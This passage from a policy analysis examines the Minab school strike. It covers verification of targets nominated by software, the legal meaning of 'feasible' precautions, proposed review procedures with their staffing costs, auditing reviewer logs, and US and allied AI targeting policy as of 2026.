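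The web search was probably the most useful of these checks, because it gives the building a name. Images are easier to misread. An analyst who believes that a compound is a naval base may mistake people running around a yard for recruits exercising, much as the strike cell in Kabul mistook water jugs and packages for explosives. Everyone who has looked at the Minab images since the strike already knew that they showed a school. Online listings can also be wrong, and a map pin can be on the wrong side of a fence. But a school listed next to the aimpoint is enough reason to stop and find out more, and an analyst could then re-examine the image to see whether it shows a school.

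The search has to start from the coordinates. An analyst who types in the name of the naval base will find the naval base.

This check belongs to positive identification, and the other two checks could easily have missed the error. If the record lists the school as part of the target, a damage estimator may treat it as a military building and look for civilian objects only around it. Watching the school during one morning of lessons would have revealed hundreds of children, but flying a drone over southern Iran before the war would have been risky. A satellite picture taken on a Friday would probably have shown an empty yard. Whether the school was on the no-strike list doesn't appear to be public.

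The number of old records on the strike list isn't public either. Suppose there were 1,000 fixed sites with a warning, and the image and web search took half an hour each. That would be 500 analyst-hours, or just over three working days for 20 people. The ten civilian-harm specialists could have done it alone in a little over six working days, while the one who remained would have needed more than 62. For 3,000 sites, 20 people would have needed about nine and a half working days, which is less than the weeks the senators say the administration spent planning. This suggests there was time for a short look at every old record, even if not for a full identification of each. It doesn't prove that Central Command had people to spare, because analysts had other work in those weeks and staffs kept adding targets.

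Some targeting specialists told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare target records with services such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person. Analysts would spend almost no time on sites where the sources agreed. A warning that there is a school at the address would also be much harder to dismiss than a notice that the record is old. But commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings they already had, so a new one would help only if someone had the time to follow it up and the authority to hold the target.

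### What the military did afterward

Within a week of the strike, the military had finished the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that American forces had hit the school. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). Its sources said that Central Command had also restricted access to interviews from a separate investigation to a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used the information to avoid mistakes.

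A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the case called for people with no role in the strike. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the DIA, which supplied the outdated data, out of the judgment about fault, but it does little to justify keeping the lessons from staffs that were using the same database. One of CNN's sources said that both reviews could have gone ahead at the same time.

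Investigators submitted their report to Central Command in April. The official told CNN that it had been delayed since then because failures going back years needed further investigation. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the November 3 elections. The report does not appear to have been officially released since.

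Northwestern University's journalism school, Medill, reported that Cooper has also said Central Command had not investigated any other allegation of civilian harm in the war. The strike on Minab became known because it killed so many children in a building that reporters could identify from satellite images. If an old record led to an attack on a family home, outsiders would find it much harder to notice, and Central Command would have little chance of finding the record without an investigation.

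## Rules and procedures that keep checking in step with nominations

At Minab, the American databases showed that target records were out of date, but senior officers could approve the targets anyway. Whether the law allowed this depends largely on the word "feasible" in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty rule on verifying targets. The United States isn't a party to that treaty, but Just Security describes the rule as binding customary law. Lawyers disagree about how it applies when software nominates more targets than a staff has time to check.

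### The dispute over "feasible"

The strict view has five steps:

1. Planners and commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective.
2. This duty covers every stage at which a mistake can enter, including the choice of how to find and sort targets.
3. Commanders choose how many nominations to accept from software and how many people will check them.
4. If they could have accepted fewer nominations or assigned more people at an acceptable military cost, a proper check was feasible.
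5. A commander who passed up a feasible check can't cite the resulting shortage of time as an excuse.

It follows that a force that chooses to nominate faster than it can check can't plead lack of time.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty covers every stage. Otherwise a staff could carefully establish that a factory was a military objective, then order pilots to bomb from so high that they couldn't tell it from civilian factories nearby. Wolf also quotes the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for an international tribunal, which wrote that a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system". On this reading, a staffing decision made months before an attack can breach the duty.

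Bo and Dorsey (2024), in *The 'Need' for Speed*, reach nearly the same conclusion from reports about Gaza. They doubt that officers can comply with the law when their superiors judge them by the number of targets they produce and give them no time to examine each one closely.

Under the usual definition, a precaution is feasible if it is practicable, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf cites the treaty's drafting records and the Red Cross's commentary on it for this definition. He also cites the Pentagon's Law of War Manual to support the view that commanders need not take every possible precaution. Military disadvantages therefore count, and one of Wolf's examples is that the same staff reviews fewer targets if each reviewer takes longer. A commander could reply that fast nomination was worth the risk because a slower campaign would have left more enemy launchers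 firing.

This reply is enough to reject the strict view as a blanket rule, but the commander still has to explain what would have been lost by waiting in the case of the particular target. The enemy sets the deadline when a launcher is about to fire, but when a staff must produce 300 targets by evening, its own commander has set the deadline and could have chosen a different one.

The commander also needs to know how many errors more checking would have prevented. A precaution that halves the number of wrong nominations prevents 100 errors per 1,000 nominations if two in ten were wrong, but five if one in 100 was wrong. Wolf therefore puts measuring the error rate first among the precautions for choosing what the software looks for. Without that figure, a commander can hardly show that the burden of more checking would have outweighed the benefit. Some duties apply however great the burden.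 Wolf writes that using software may amount to an indiscriminate attack if it produces an extremely high share of wrong nominations and reviewers don't correct them.

The American position is more forgiving, requiring only that the attacker had a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful. Just Security accepts that feasibility depends on the time and resources available, but argues that it requires at least reasonably current data. It adds that, under American doctrine, targeting officers should not simply accept a label inherited from a database.

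Writers also disagree about the consequences of a failure to check. Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, argues that such a failure isn't itself a war crime but can be evidence of one, and that the failure at Minab was so obvious that targeting staff could hardly deny having accepted the risk. Just Security argues that an error from an old database falls well short of intent and that dereliction of duty is the more realistic charge. Neither accounts for the later report that commanders had bypassed warnings. Those warnings apparently showed that the record was old, not that the building was a school, so they support a charge of neglect better than one of intent.

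### Planned and urgent strikes

A staff with weeks to plan a strike can rarely claim that a half-hour search of recent images wasn't feasible. Urgent strikes are harder to judge. RUSI describes time-sensitive targets as existing only for a limited period, so that commanders must prioritize them or accept more risk.

Staffs can do much of the checking for urgent strikes before any target appears. They can map the schools and clinics in an area, settle who may approve what, and keep some reviewers free. When a suspected launcher appears, reviewers only have to check whether it is a launcher and who is near it. A commander who had six months to prepare but kept only one reviewer on duty has a weaker excuse for inadequate checking than a commander surprised by an invasion, even if both had four minutes to check the target.

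### Seven procedures and their costs

Andersin concludes that commanders must take sufficient time to verify what software recommends. *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (Zhou and Greipl, 2024), a post on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, proposes limits on how militaries design and use such software. A staff needs more specific rules that state how many hours to allow for verification.

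The table is for a hypothetical staff that receives 500 nominations a day: 300 launchers and vehicles in the open, 150 ordinary buildings, and 50 buildings that are crowded or whose use is disputed. The hours are illustrative.

| Procedure | Analyst-hours a day | Failure it addresses | How it becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit nominations to review capacity | None, but some targets wait | Reviewers rush to clear a long queue | The commander raises the limit without adding people |
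| Set required checks by target type | 950 | Hard targets get easy checks | Staff enter a building as a simpler type |
| Block approval when a record expires | 50 | Old evidence | An edit resets the date, or waivers become routine |
| Use a second reviewer who hasn't seen the score | 200 | Deference to the software | A colleague mentions the score |
| Assign someone to argue against the strike | 100 | Staff fit everything to one explanation | Everyone learns to ignore the objections |
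| Plant known errors | 35 | Reviewers have stopped looking | Reviewers learn to spot the fakes |
| Log review time and sources, and audit the logs | 58 | Staff record checks that nobody made | Reviewers open files without reading them |
| Total | 1,393 | | |

The total would require 175 people working eight-hour shifts, compared with 157 if every nomination got a flat 2.5 hours and none of these safeguards applied.

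**Limits on nominations.** The daily limit follows from the staff available:

nominations a day = reviewers × hours per shift / average hours per nomination

Here the average is about 2.8 hours per nomination, so 80 reviewers could handle about 230 nominations a day of the same mix. No military appears to have published a limit like this. American doctrine instead limits the checks, by advising against vetting every target. A limit on nominations may also have a military benefit, because it forces commanders to choose among targets. RUSI cites evidence from Ukraine and NATO exercises that staffs can divert surveillance to less important targets. But if the software just forwards the 230 highest-scoring nominations, the limit does not address errors among them. The staff should also keep some capacity free for urgent cases.

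**Checks by target type.** The 950 hours allow 15 minutes for each launcher or vehicle, 2.5 hours for each ordinary building and 10 hours for each difficult one. Several militaries already vary their checks by target type. American rules require less work on obvious military equipment, and Britain refers some very sensitive targets to ministers. The rule can sort targets by facts that an outsider can verify, such as whether the object has a roof, to make it harder to relabel them.

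The rule also has to specify what counts as a check. Wolf distinguishes a "human plausibility test", in which an operator asks whether a nomination looks right, from applying a feature that the software hasn't used. New evidence can still be nearly useless if it has little to do with the likely mistake. Wolf's example of an additional feature is the reported check that people on Lavender's list were male. For a building, a better rule would require at least one recent source that could show the building has a different use.

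When a target record passes its expiry date, software can block its approval until someone looks again, whereas a warning would leave the decision to a hurried officer. If 100 of the 500 records have expired, rechecking them at half an hour each takes 50 analyst-hours, plus a wait of perhaps several days where no recent image exists. The age limit that American commands must already set for target intelligence could trigger the block. Bo writes that targeting software already has functions that flag old data and prompt further checks, and that failing to configure them properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions.

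The time limit should run from the last observation, not the last edit. Each waiver should name one target, one officer and one reason, so that nobody can waive 200 records at once. No-strike lists need the same rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the pace of targeting makes it extremely hard to supplement these lists by hand with aid workers' reports, photographs and videos.

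**A second reviewer who hasn't seen the score** receives the coordinates and the raw evidence, writes down what the place appears to be, and only then sees the software's answer. At an hour per building, reviewing the 200 buildings takes 200 analyst-hours. Mixing in some ordinary buildings that nobody has nominated would help, because a reviewer who knows that every file is a proposed target already knows how the software classified it. Hiding the score can't correct a wrong coordinate or an error in a database that both reviewers use. Even the American vetting agencies read the command's description of a target before they vote. No public rule appears to require a reviewer to work without the software's score.

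Assigning someone to argue against the strike takes 100 analyst-hours, at two hours for each of the 50 difficult buildings. That person builds the best innocent explanation and names an observation that would decide between it and the hostile one. Software could help, and War on the Rocks published an argument that doctrine should require systems to show competing hypotheses and uncertainty, even if that makes them slower. Public sources don't make clear whether American strike cells have assigned this role to anyone since the Kabul strike. Objections are harder to ignore if the commander must answer each one in writing. If no objection has changed a decision in three months, the role has probably become ceremonial.

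An officer outside the review team plants ten false nominations a day, such as a clinic described as a command post, and counts how many the reviewers reject. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of bags. Ten fakes might take ten hours to prepare and 25 hours to review. If reviewers catch eight, their true catch rate could be from about 44 to 97 percent, so one day's result is of little use. If they catch 80 of 100 over ten days, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 percent.

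A fake nomination that reached a strike list could also kill people, so the system has to remove every fake before anyone assigns a weapon. Putting the fakes at uninhabited coordinates would be safer but would make them easier to recognize. No military appears to have said publicly that it tests reviewers this way.

At almost no labor cost, software can log when a reviewer opens and closes each source. The 58 hours cover an auditor's eight-hour day and full checks of 20 files. Bo points to newer tools for recording decisions, including blockchain audit trails, which make later changes to a record easier to detect.

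### Auditing a day of 500 approvals

Suppose an auditor receives the log below, which covers one day. "New evidence" means the reviewer opened at least one source that the software hadn't used. The duty roster lists 40 reviewers on eight-hour shifts.

| Targets | Approved | Rejected | Average time per case | Approvals with new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers and vehicles in the open | 300 | 9 | 5 minutes | 285 (95%) |
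| Buildings on the prewar list | 80 | 1 | 12 minutes | 60 (75%) |
| Buildings nominated that week | 120 | 0 | 4 minutes | 6 (5%) |
| All | 500 | 10 | 5.9 minutes | 351 (70%) |

The reviewers had 320 hours for 510 decisions, or about 38 minutes each. The log accounts for only 50 of those hours. They may have had other duties or read printouts that the system couldn't record, so the auditor should ask. But a shortage of staff doesn't explain the short reviews unless the other 270 hours were spent on urgent work.

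The daily averages look tolerable. Seventy percent of the approvals were supported by new evidence, and five minutes with a fresh picture may be enough for a launcher in a field. Twelve minutes may also be enough for a building on the prewar list, if the file shows an earlier full check and the reviewer was only looking for changes.

Checking the 120 newly nominated buildings at 2.5 hours each would have taken 300 analyst-hours, but analysts spent only eight. If an earlier sample audit found that 10 percent of such nominations are wrong, thorough reviewers should have rejected about 12. The chance that all 120 were correct is 0.9 to the power 120, or about three in a million. A less troubling explanation is that junior analysts had already removed the bad ones, and an earlier log should then list those rejections. If there is no such log, the auditor can fully check 20 of the buildings in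 50 hours. At a 10 percent error rate, the chance of finding at least one wrong target among them is 88 percent.

Once reviewers know which measure the auditor watches, they can game it. If the command requires ten minutes per case, they can leave files open while they do something else. A rejection quota gives them a reason to throw out good targets, and a rule about new evidence leads them to open an image and close it again. Faking all three measures while also catching planted errors is harder. A reviewer who spends 25 minutes on each file and catches two of ten planted errors needs help more urgently than one who spends eight minutes and catches nine. The other measures are still needed because planted errors test only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant.

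### The objection that delay also costs lives

Many officers think safeguards like these would lose battles. RUSI found practitioners who argued that NATO's enemies don't feel bound by such rules, so slowing NATO's operations creates an unacceptable risk. JAPCC's *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from a NATO-linked air power center, warns that the alliance can't handle hundreds of targets a day and proposes to raise its capacity more than tenfold without adding targeting staff. The Cipher Brief's *The limits of human oversight at machine speed* argues that the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision.

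The objection has force because an enemy launcher can kill people while an analyst searches a database. Let *p* be the chance that a nomination is wrong, *C* the number of civilians a mistaken strike would kill, *q* the chance that a real target kills people during the delay, and *L* the number it would kill. If the check catches every error and the target doesn't escape, waiting saves lives on average when

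*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *q* × *L*

With a 10 percent chance of error, five civilians at risk and four people in danger from a real target, waiting is better if *q* is below about 14 percent. For a launcher that reviewers can identify with 99 percent confidence, the limit falls to about 1 percent, so they should usually not wait. For a weapons store that won't harm anyone in the next few hours, *q* is close to zero, so waiting is usually better. This calculation shows which targets the objection applies to, but it isn't the legal test, which Wolf notes has no fixed ratio of harms to benefits.

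In the 500-nomination example, checking launchers and vehicles takes 75 of the 950 hours, which ten people could cover in one eight-hour shift. Buildings take the other 875 hours. A force could therefore check urgent targets quickly and spend longer on most of the rest. Problems arise when a commander uses a launcher's deadline to justify spending four minutes checking an apartment block.

Speed also has military drawbacks. RUSI warns that false radio or radar signals could trick a fast-moving force into wasting ammunition on decoys. Some practitioners told its researchers that automated decisions could endanger their own side. Bo and Dorsey cite *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023) on the value of "tactical patience", which gives a staff time to see more, understand more and develop more options. They also report criticism that theories about deciding faster than the enemy came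 from settings such as air combat and don't suit urban combat well. The duty to verify targets protects civilians and still applies when the enemy breaks the law.

Some proposals would set a minimum time for a decision. ARI's *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show* discusses a five-second floor for autonomous systems and concedes that it could be a disadvantage against an enemy without one. Five seconds might be enough for an operator to read the screen, but not to look at any other evidence. For nominated buildings, requiring the operator to open a new source would improve checking more than a timer would.

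JAPCC's proposal would raise capacity tenfold with the same people, so each target would get a tenth of the human time. According to RUSI, one European general has described a larger ambition, to identify 3,000 targets a day. Checking all of them at 2.5 hours each would require 938 people on duty, though the general may intend to check most of them in some other way.

### Policy in late 2026

Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, doesn't cover software that only nominates targets, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that President Trump has ordered an update to the directive, and that some Democrats in Congress fear the change will weaken safety rules and human involvement. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With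 Focus on Maven* (2026), a March 2026 memo from the deputy defense secretary set out plans to give the Maven targeting software stable funding as a "program of record", and every regional command already used it.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, quote Admiral Cooper of Central Command as saying that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot. However, Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a software company's blog, reports that the Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine in April to include "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Wondrasek concludes that a human will no longer always pull the trigger, but the quoted phrase doesn't establish this, because "actions" might mean sending a drone to take another look. Cooper's promise doesn't guarantee careful checking either, since an officer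 who signs every 45 seconds is also making final decisions.

Congress has considered rules that would cover nomination software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a provision in the House defense bill that would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions on force, including target development. In the Senate, a bill from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) includes "intelligence support to lethal targeting" in one of its definitions. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. These were still proposals in the summer. Guidelines would help an auditor most if they specified required checks and logs, because people can easily claim to have met a general demand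 for human judgment.

NATO members set their own policies on human control, and these vary. The edition of NATO's targeting doctrine that RUSI cites dates from November 2021, and the alliance now uses Maven too. Britain promises "context-appropriate human involvement", yet its targeting organization lists "automation by default, human by exception" among its principles. The team building Britain's new digital targeting network also wants legal and ethical checks to "accelerate tempo, not constrain it". RUSI rightly objects that such checks add steps and so inherently slow the process. Outside NATO, Australia's March 2026 policy on military AI contains principles but no operational standard for reviewing targets that AI recommends, according to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

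Israel says it uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage of targeting. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, describes later stages in which staff corroborate the intelligence and legal advisers review the facts and the lawfulness of an attack. Corroboration could mean spending two hours on new evidence or 20 seconds listening to a man's voice.
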